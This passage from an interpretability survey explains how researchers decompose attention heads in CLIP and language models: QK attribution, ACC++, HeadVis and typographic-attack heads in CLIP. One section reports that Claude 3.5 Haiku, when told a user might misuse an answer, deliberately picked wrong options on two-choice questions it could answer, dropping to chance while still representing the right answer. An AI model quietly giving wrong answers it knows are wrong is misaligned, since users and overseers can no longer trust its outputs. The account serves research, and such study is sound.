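Removing ten random heads also helped. The best of five random sets raised worst-group accuracy to 57.7%, about 15 points below the result from removing the location heads. The method worked less well in the largest model, ViT-H, where worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3% and accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

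Heads chosen by hand may also carry evidence about the bird. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) compares a model's wrong predictions with its right ones on images where the background is misleading, to separate heads that carry the background from heads that carry the class.

### From patches to a segmentation

Adding up the terms by patch instead gives a map of how much each part of the image contributes to the match with a sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues computed such maps for the correct class of 4,276 ImageNet images, subtracted the average map over all classes, and marked every patch above a threshold as part of the object. This labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 65.7% for attention weights alone and 70.3% for the best of the other methods tested. Attention weight is again a poor measure of influence here, because it leaves out what each head moves and whether that points towards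 the class.

We can also split the contributions by both head and patch. For one photograph, head 22.13 wrote strongly in the direction of "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the Eiffel Tower were responsible.

The sum assigns each contribution to the position the head read from, but by the late layers the vector at that position may include information from elsewhere in the image. The accuracy of the segmentations suggests that these vectors still mostly represent their own patch, although the formula doesn't guarantee this.

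### The same split in a convolutional network

A convolutional classifier such as InceptionV1 ends by averaging each neuron's activations over the image and applying one matrix of weights. Its logits are therefore an exact sum of contributions from each last-layer neuron at each position. Each of these neurons has already combined many kinds of earlier neuron across many positions and applied a ReLU to the result, so the logits don't split exactly into contributions from earlier layers.

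Skip connections alone are not enough for the method to work. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) explain that it fails on the version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder because a ReLU follows each addition, as in the original ResNet.

This ResNet does have one attention layer, at the very end, which pools the grid into a single vector. Bu and Gandelsman split its output by head, by grid point and by the neurons of the last convolutional layer. Each pair of a neuron and a head writes in a single direction, because its contribution is always some number times the same row of the head's OV matrix, so replacing the pair's output with that direction left accuracy at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons, with all heads combined, lowered accuracy to 66.9%.

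A neuron-head pair can respond to something more specific than the neuron does. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, and its pairing with one head responds most to butterflies on clothing. Keeping the top 20% of pairs and averaging the rest lowered accuracy by about 5 points. But many pairs still respond to several unrelated things. The analysis also starts at the last convolutional layer, whereas the transformer's sum has a term for every layer.

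### Head specialisation beyond CLIP

TextSpan requires a space that images and texts share. For vision transformers without one, *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* automatically splits the output into contributions and maps each one into CLIP's space with a linear function.

For models that generate text, researchers can use the unembedding instead. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for the tokens that best reconstruct a head's output across many inputs. In Mistral-7B, a language model, they found heads whose top tokens were months, nationalities or numbers. They then ranked heads by how well country names alone could reconstruct their output. Reversing the sign of the top eight heads' outputs, less than 1% of all heads, made the model noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other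 questions fell less, and reversing random heads had no significant effect.

They had similar results with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Reversing the outputs of 16 heads removed almost all colour words from its captions, while the captions kept more than 80% of their original quality score. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%. Many of the heads most relevant to a dataset of handwritten digits were also among the most relevant to a dataset of house numbers. These results include indirect effects, which the CLIP decomposition leaves out.

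A whole head may still be too coarse a unit. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) finds specialisation in the principal components of a head's output, the directions in which it varies most, and learns a separate scaling factor for each. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), this gave an accuracy of 0.86 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.75 for a linear adjustment of the final image vector. Information that is easy to use in separate heads can evidently be hard to recover after the model adds their outputs together.

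### Heads that read text in images

CLIP can classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" is written across it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced such errors to particular heads. They wrote wrong class names on photographs and trained a linear classifier to recover the written word from the class token after each layer. Its accuracy was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the model and exceeded 99% at the end. Recognition of the object itself improved gradually.

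The researchers then ranked heads by the share of the class token's attention to patches that went to text in the image. The top head in their smallest model attended more to patches when an image contained text. Otherwise it attended mostly to the class token, much as language-model heads attend to the first token. Forcing the selected heads to attend to the class token weakened the text's effect, and forcing them to attend to the patches strengthened it. Removing at most 10.1% of a model's heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added text by up to 22 points, while accuracy on the unaltered photographs fell by less than one point.

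In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) objected that a head can attend to writing without passing on its content. They trained sparse dictionaries on the late layers, with a separate set of features for each head, and scored the features in two ways. The clarity score measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature. It is low for text features because they respond to writing in otherwise unrelated pictures. The text attribution score measures how much a feature's activation depends on patches with writing. In the heads they selected using either score, the researchers redirected all of the class token's attention to the class token itself.

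The table gives the average accuracy of five CLIP models at naming the object:

| Heads selected by | No added text | Mixed attacks | Sticky notes, first set | Sticky notes, second set | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Attention (Hufe and colleagues) | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
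| Text attribution score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The clarity-based selection had its largest advantage over the attention-based selection on the first set of sticky notes, which has only 171 images. In the largest model, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on photographs without added text. Suppressing a head only when its output for an image was unusually large reduced this loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit.

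Liu and colleagues also suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model. On the generated text, the average effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. The clarity-based selection beat every random set, but in the largest model it beat the best one by only 0.2 points.

The dictionaries were not essential for finding the heads. A ranking that used gradients directly, without any features, predicted the effect of suppressing each head better than the text attribution score did, though slightly worse than the clarity score did. The heads seem to detect the look of writing rather than its meaning. When the researchers replaced words with scrambled characters, the smallest model's heads kept almost the same ranking by text attribution score. Suppressing these heads should therefore also impair the reading of legitimate text, but Liu and colleagues did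 not measure this effect.

In the 2023 study, TextSpan described head 23.13 of ViT-L with museums, digital collages and magazine clippings. Liu and colleagues classify head 23.13 of what appears to be the same model as a text-reading head, and both of the example text features they show belong to it. Museum displays and magazine clippings often contain writing, so TextSpan's descriptions may have captured the setting but missed the text that the head responds to.

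The method transferred only partly to larger models that answer questions about images. On the easiest set of images with misleading text, removing the selected heads raised accuracy from 49.9% to 52.3% in Gemma-3 12B and from 74.1% to 75.8% in Qwen3-VL 8B. In InternVL3.5 8B, removing them made almost no difference, and two training runs of the dictionaries often selected different heads in the deeper layers.

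## Multiple-choice answers: why a head attends where it does

The CLIP decomposition takes the attention weights as given. It shows which patches a head read from and what the head wrote, but not why it attended to those patches. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers developed for large language models, also didn't explain why heads attended where they did, and for some prompts that was the most important step.

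When Claude 3.5 Haiku receives the question "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, followed by "Answer: (", it correctly continues with "B". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to explain how the model's attention heads find the right option.

### What the earlier graphs left out

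An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later features or to the logits. The first graphs took their features from transcoders, auxiliary networks that replace the MLP layers and use a small number of active features instead of neurons. A transcoder works on one token position at a time, so every edge between two positions passes through attention heads.

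To keep these edges linear, the researchers froze the attention patterns and added up the contributions of all heads. For the question about the war, the resulting graph had a direct edge from features for "B" on the option's label to the logit for "B". This showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to "B", but not why it had attended to "B" rather than "A" or "C".

Kamath and colleagues hypothesized that, in the missing steps, earlier heads copy "B" to the position of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. At the end of the prompt, a head's query would match that feature, so the head would attend to "1945" and copy "B" from there. Later heads would use this information to attend to the letter itself. The researchers couldn't test this with the first graphs because those graphs contained no information about queries and keys.

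### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A sparse autoencoder can rewrite the stream vectors at the destination and the source as sums of features:

x_i = Σ_m f_m d_m + c + e_i and x_j = Σ_n g_n d_n + c + e_j.

Here d_m is the direction of feature m, f_m is its activation at the destination, and g_n is the activation of feature n at the source. The vector c is a constant, and e_i and e_j are the errors, the parts of each stream vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Multiplying out the score gives

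x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_m Σ_n f_m g_n (d_mᵀ W_QK d_n) + terms with c, e_i or e_j.

Each pair of features contributes one term, and the terms add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. They sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

In a made-up example, the last position of the prompt has one active feature, "answer needed", plus the constant. The position of "1945" has two, "correct answer" and "year". Each cell in the table is the product of the two activations and the strength W_QK gives to the pair.

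| Destination | "Correct answer", activation 2 | "Year", activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer needed", activation 2 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Constant, counted as 1 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 |

The score for "1945" is 5, and most of it comes from the pair "answer needed" and "correct answer". At the other two years, only the "year" feature is active, so their scores are 1 − 1 = 0. If these are the only three sources, softmax gives "1945" a weight of 0.987. Without the "answer needed" feature, the scores would be 0 for "1945" and −1 for the others, and the weight would fall to 0.576.

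The right-hand column adds the same amount to every option's score, so it has no effect on these weights, but it would still appear in a list of the terms for "1945" alone. This is because QK attribution explains each score separately and doesn't show how the softmax weighs the scores against each other. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the terms for the other sources, including negative terms that reduce attention, but they had to search for the important ones by hand.

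### Which heads carry an edge

A large model has so many heads that researchers also need to know which ones to examine. For an edge from a source feature with activation a_s and direction d_s to a target feature with activation a_t and direction d_t, Kamath and colleagues define a head's loading as

a_s a_t (d_tᵀ W_OV d_s) A_ij.

A head has a large loading if its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature and the head attends to the source. If two heads have the same OV circuit but attention weights of 0.9 and 0.05, the first has 18 times the loading of the second.

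This formula covers a single attention layer. In the transcoder graphs, an edge could span many layers, and the information could pass through many different chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, ten layers allow about 138 billion paths, not counting the different positions a chain can pass through.

Kamath and colleagues avoided this by describing the stream as features at every layer, so each edge connects neighbouring layers and crosses only one attention layer. A chain of heads then becomes a chain of edges, and researchers can examine the features at each step.

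They had also tried training autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, and replacing attention layers with multitoken transcoders. According to an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal for Anthropic's interpretability research, each feature in a multitoken transcoder moves between positions using its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. With both alternatives, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs. The drawback of the method they chose is that its edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and rely on gradients, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

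### "Correct answer" features

For the question about the war, a fairly small group of heads carried the edges from option B. Luger and colleagues describe the main interaction as between a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key feature for "correct answer". Kamath and colleagues also found that the constant part of the query interacts with the "correct answer" features. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to choose an option.

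To test this, the researchers changed the "correct answer" features on the key side only. They suppressed these features on the tokens of option B, then also added them to the tokens of option A or option C. The model's answer changed to the option where they added the features. They steered all the tokens from the start of one option's text to the start of the next option's text, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect comes from the position of "1945" alone.

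The experiment supports the middle part of the hypothesis, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises the correct answer. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War II" in the question. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace this step further because error terms hid much of the input from other positions.

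### When the model withholds the answer

The same heads help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes gets questions wrong that it can answer correctly. In preliminary experiments described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

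The model still seemed to represent which answer was right, since the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option for 93% of the questions. But the heads often attended to the wrong option, so the error arose in the attention layers rather than in a later step that reversed a correct choice.

QK attribution pointed to a pair of features that lowered the score. The query-side feature, which the researchers named "refuse and redirect", is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. It interacted with "harm detection" features on the key side. In one head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with "correct answer". The pair that normally selects the right answer was therefore still active, but a second pair counteracted it.

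Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%, even when the researchers suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. On the key side, suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option did not reliably help, but adding it to the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that several layers may contribute to assessing harm, and that error terms may also play a part.

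### An objection from questions that come last

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a "correct answer" feature can't be the whole explanation. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the model from using the question while it processes the options, so it can't mark any of them as correct. Similarly, the model can't mark "rock" as the winning hand before it has read whether the other option is "paper" or "scissors".

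The post compares the two orders in three Llama 3 models, testing each model on a set of questions where it scored above 90% with either order. For each order, the post lists the heads that together account for 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The two lists were nearly identical, and the top heads ranked the same in both. The post concludes that these models mainly use some other mechanism for both orders.

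This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the same heads can respond to different features. A head could match a "correct answer" feature when the question comes first and something else when the question comes last, and a list of heads would look the same in both cases. The post acknowledges this possibility and notes that direct effects show only part of a circuit. It didn't examine queries and keys, and Kamath and colleagues tested a different model. The theoretical argument still shows that a model that answers well when the question comes last must have at least one other way of choosing.

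### "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues also returned to induction. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The earlier graph for this prompt again showed only that the predicted "Sally" came from the "Sally" in the prompt.

In the two-layer models, an induction head matched the current token with each earlier position's record of the token before it. The heads that carry "Sally" to the end of this prompt match more loosely. One part of their attention score favours any name, and another favours the name of an aunt or uncle. In the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the input to the keys at "Sally". The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

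They suspect that they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many changes.

The first step of the circuit also differs from the simple account. A small group of heads moves "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". The largest terms in their scores pair a "first name" feature at the destination with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr" at the source, although a previous-token head could move the same information by position alone. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis but expect it to matter, for example because "Sally" should attend to the nearest title when a text contains several.

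A score can also contain several independent matches. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". One strong term pairs "Mary" at the destination with "token after Mary" at the source, and another matches "name of aunt or uncle" at both positions. The two cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. A head that compared only one direction at the destination with one at the source could not keep the cross terms weak, for the same reason that "keep … in mind" also promoted "keep … in bay" in the one-layer model.

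In another example, the heads transform the information they move. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model outputs "grand" (large). A limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" features to "large" features. Suppressing "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model predict "petit" or words with similar meanings.

### Concordance and discordance heads

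Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question.

"Yes" traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both received strong input from features at "banana", so those inputs alone did not explain why the answers differed. They differed because concordance heads carried the edges for "yellow", while discordance heads carried them for "red".

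QK attribution showed why these heads attend where they do. They read from "banana" while the model processes the colour word. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and the pair "red" and "banana" has the reverse effect. Which group attends therefore depends on whether the two words fit together, and that group then writes a signal indicating whether they do.

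On the "yellow" prompt, the researchers added a "red" feature to the heads' queries and suppressed a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of one of these heads could also reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

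The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", a feature for numbers five apart interacts with the feature for "5" or "6". Here too, the model doesn't seem to work out the sum first.

A test that doesn't use features also supports this explanation. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. Elhage and colleagues had applied a similar test to the OV circuit to look for copying. It remains unclear how many kinds of relationship these heads can check.

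### Reading directions from a head's own weights

QK attribution can only be as good as its dictionary of features, and whatever the dictionary misses ends up in the error terms. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, take their directions from the head itself instead. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), uses the singular value decomposition, which rewrites W_QK as

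W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

The vectors u_k are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors v_k, and σ_k is the strength of each pair. The score becomes

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

A head in GPT-2 small has 64-dimensional keys, so this sum has at most 64 terms, each pairing u_k only with the matching v_k. Often only a few terms matter, and we can split each of those into contributions from the components that wrote to the residual stream.

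ACC looks for the fewest components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the source if those components had not written to that subspace. Softmax makes this hard to compute, so Franco and Crovella replaced the attention weight with a linear quantity, the source's score minus the average score of the other sources. This difference is always positive when the source receives more than an equal share of the attention.

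They applied ACC recursively to trace circuits from a single run of the model, without a second prompt. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, reports that the subspaces were consistently small and the circuits were comparable to those from other methods. Intervening on the signals changed the model's performance but barely changed the residual stream. Using ACC, they also found signals that produce attention sinks. On the indirect-object task, these signals are at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B.

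The linear quantity can be misleading, however. If a source scores 4 and two others score 0, its advantage over the average of the others is 4 and its attention weight is 0.965. If the others score 4 and −8, its advantage rises to 6 but its weight falls to 0.5, because one other high score affects the softmax more than a low average does.

### ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) measures the attention weight itself. Its method, ACC++, treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. It estimates how much each signal adds to the weight by collecting gradients as it scales the signals from zero to full size. It then removes signals in order of importance, recomputes the softmax after each removal, and stops when the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the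 heads that wrote the signals produces a graph.

Franco and colleagues compared the sizes of the graphs on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and completing a year so that it is later than a given one.

| Task | Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
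| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Gender pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |

Most signals in these graphs used only one singular direction. On the indirect-object task, removing some of these signals often affected performance, even though the residual stream kept a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 with the original.

Rotary encoding would normally require a separate W_QK for every distance between tokens. ACC++ applies the rotations to the stream vectors instead, so one matrix per head is enough and the calculation still accounts for position. This works if the query and key matrices have full rank, as they did in all three models.

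The signals have no labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from texts that activate it strongly. A judge, also a language model, then tried to use the description to tell such texts from random ones. It did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Beating chance is a modest requirement, meant to separate signals from noise, and the share of signals that met it was lowest in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

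ACC++ also revises the account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The graphs for individual prompts fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. Name mover 9.9 was active in both but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to". As a result, head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, the circuit relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. The same head therefore does the same job using different information, a possibility that the post on multiple-choice questions could not rule out.

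In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the graphs grouped by the wording of the sentence. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared many components but used partly different signals. Languages with closer genetic relationships had more similar graphs (a correlation of 0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

The threshold is still a rule of thumb, and ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to write a signal.

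### Contrastive covariances

A third approach starts from a feature that researchers already suspect. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect a head's queries along with two sets of keys, one that matches the query in the feature and one that doesn't. They average the products of queries and keys in each set and subtract:

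ΔC = average of q k₊ᵀ − average of q k₋ᵀ.

Suppose queries have the form (a, 1) and keys the form (b, 1), where a and b are 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and both categories are equally common. The average outer product of query and key is (1 0; 0 1) when the categories match and (−1 0; 0 1) when they differ. Subtracting the second matrix from the first leaves (2 0; 0 0). The second entry of the vectors drops out, so the head compares categories using the first. In general, the singular vectors of ΔC give the directions that encode the feature in queries and in keys, and its rank is the number of such directions in each.

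Lee and colleagues first checked this on small attention heads they had trained to match two known variables. The method found the correct number of dimensions when the head had enough of them to represent both variables separately. When the head had too few, it represented the variables in shared dimensions, and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

They then studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, where some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, including fruit, animals and vehicles, took up a single dimension. Swapping two items' coordinates in this five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other. Swapping coordinates in a random subspace of the same size had far less effect.

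In another test, the model read which object was in which box, such as jam in box Z, and then had to name the box that held one of the objects, much like choosing a letter in a multiple-choice question. Some heads matched the object by its place in the list, using a subspace of two or three dimensions, and by its identity, using a subspace of nine or ten. Changing either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

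Splitting the query into these two parts and a remainder also splits each attention score into three. In Lee and colleagues' example, identity contributed more than order, but part of the score remained unexplained. The method needs no trained dictionary, but researchers must know which feature to look for. For instance, they could use it to test whether a head responds to "correct answer", but they would not have found "refuse and redirect" with it unless they had already suspected such a feature.

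## A line-width head: one head with several jobs

The answer-selecting heads in the previous section got their label from a multiple-choice prompt, just as GPT-2's name movers got theirs from sentences about Mary and John. Kamath and colleagues label heads by what the heads do on the prompt under study, but don't expect them to do only that on other text. For example, researchers first studied one early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku because it measures the width of lines, but it also links the pieces of split words and the two tokens of a year.

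### Measuring the width of a line

Source code, emails and court rulings often limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To predict the next line break, a model has to work out this limit, count the characters in the current line and check whether the next word fits. Its input is tokens, which carry no explicit character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

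At each newline token, the model represents the width of the line that has just ended. The line-width head helps compute this width by attending from each newline to the one before it, using character counts from heads in the previous layer. Other heads then compare this width with the number of characters in the unfinished line.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the heads involved in counting on a wider range of text. Some that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline attended instead to "@@", a delimiter in git diffs, which record changes to code. A line count might sensibly restart there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew some of the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of the line break. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same place. Most only moderately changed the probability of a line break, which was 0.79 before the insertion.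 The few that changed it substantially were mostly strings used in code or as delimiters.

### HeadVis

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues returned to the line-width head with HeadVis, a tool for studying heads on ordinary text. A neuron has one activation per token, so researchers can highlight the tokens where it is most active. A head is harder to display because it has a weight for every pair of positions and moves a whole vector between them. HeadVis colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any source, and pointing at a token shows where it attends. The tool also groups examples by the strength of attention and ranks destination and source tokens by the head's average attention. For a single pair of tokens, it can run QK attribution and split the head's output into features.

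Researchers can find candidates by sorting all heads by simple measures, such as how much each head attends to the previous token. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that HeadVis was available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models.

### Newlines, split words and years

HeadVis showed three distinct behaviours in the line-width head:

| Behaviour | Example | Attends from | Attends to |
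|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines | the end of a line | the newline | an earlier newline |
| Split words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Years | "1776", split into "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |

Luger and colleagues found few examples that didn't fit any of these descriptions. But tokens that look different to a reader can have similar queries and keys, so the head could still have been doing the same thing in all three cases.

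To check, the researchers took the token pairs between which the head moved the longest vectors. They collected the query at each destination, the key at each source and the vector moved between them. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the behaviours formed separate clusters along the first few of these directions. The researchers had labelled the pairs by fixed rules about their tokens, such as a "1" directly before a three-digit number, so the labels did not depend on the clusters.

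Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Queries can differ greatly in a direction that has no effect on the attention scores, and behaviours can differ in directions that PCA leaves out. A more direct test would be to find weights for three separate heads, one for each behaviour, that together reproduce the original head's output.

The researchers also tried different years in the same prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This was unexpected, because QK attribution on individual examples had suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. It paired a feature for "1" at the source with a feature for the three-digit ending at the destination, and the tokenizer splits all of those years in this way.

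Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this cutoff. An attribution explains one pair of tokens, and a correct explanation of "1776" fits either range. The researchers had to vary the year systematically to find the cutoff.

### The answer-selecting head on other text

When Luger and colleagues examined one of the answer-selecting heads, none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. Such questions make up a small share of ordinary text, so a model would be unlikely to have a head that handles only them. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head does, which the researchers say is typical of middle layers. PCA didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

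The researchers then looked at which features the head used. In every example they studied, the OV circuit copied content from the source, much as an induction head does. The QK circuit matched a feature marking content as relevant with a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content was the correct answer. The same pattern held for a sentiment-classification prompt and a dialogue between two speakers, but with entirely different features.

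This could be one general job or many jobs of the same form. To investigate, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that gave similar keys. Suppose three features point in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and

W_K = (1 1 0; 0 0 1).

The first two features are perpendicular in the residual stream, but both produce the key (1, 0), so any query matches them equally well.

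The head treated the "correct answer" feature in much this way. The features with the most similar keys were nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream, but they also marked relevant content, in contexts other than multiple choice. In the line-width head, however, the features most closely matched to one of its year features were all about years.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selecting head has one job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the job precise enough to check against every text. A loose description such as "relevant content" is easy to fit to new examples.

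### A head that attends to the odd one out

The third head attends mostly between place names, along with some names of people and sports teams. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team for which Kidd is best known. This led Luger and colleagues to write sentences in which one item didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

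They then generated 185 sentences, each of which named five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities were slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's W_Q and W_K, the similarity between the country's query and those cities' keys was −0.47, while for foreign cities it was about zero. The head can favor the foreign city without a positive match because softmax compares the sources with one another. If the foreign city scores 0 and each of the other four scores −3, the foreign city gets 83% of the attention weight on the five.

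On ordinary text, the rule was much harder to see. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

In the text about Zambia, this head also attended from "Ivory" to "a", where an earlier head had written Zambia features. In the QK attribution, the strongest feature pair was Ivory Coast at the destination and Zambia at the source. The researchers couldn't tell from the tokens or this head's attention pattern where the Zambia feature came from, so they had to search the other heads for one that attended from "a" to an earlier token related to Zambia.

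Swapping in "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, gave 0.10, and the other 51 African countries had a median of 0.27. That median is higher than the value for Zambia, as the rule predicts, but still far below the original 0.87, so a mismatch between the countries can't be the only influence on the attention score.

### How common are heads with several jobs?

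In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had already tried to describe every head in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the combined outputs of its heads, taken just before the output matrix. Each feature's direction has one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes. If a feature's slices had length 3 for one head, 1 for another and zero for the rest, the first head's share would be 75%.

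For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features in which the head had the largest share. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

That figure depends on how people judge whether two features belong to the same job. In the models they studied, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features that each predict one particular token, such as "board". A reader easily recognises these as cases of one rule. The features of the answer-selecting head are less obviously connected, so the same procedure could count that head as polysemantic even if it has one general job.

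Heads with the same label can also do different things. Kissane and colleagues found that some of the seemingly redundant induction heads in GPT-2 small respond mainly to long repeated stretches of text, while others respond to short repeats.

Head 10.7 in the same model is an exception. McDougall and colleagues found that it has one main role, copy suppression, across the entire training distribution. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found only that it favoured wrong answers. Studying a head on one task can therefore mislead researchers even when the head has a single job, so they have to examine it on ordinary text to learn what it does in general.

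### Why a head differs from a neuron

Some neurons also have several jobs, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. But a neuron can write to the residual stream in only one direction, while a head can write in as many directions as its value vector has entries. Suppose a neuron and a head both respond to years and to newlines:

| | Adds for a year | Adds for a newline |
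|---|---|---|
| Neuron | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Head | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

A later layer can detect years by multiplying the head's output by (1, 0) and newlines by multiplying it by (0, 1). It can't distinguish the two cases from the neuron's output alone, so it needs a second neuron that responds differently to years and newlines.

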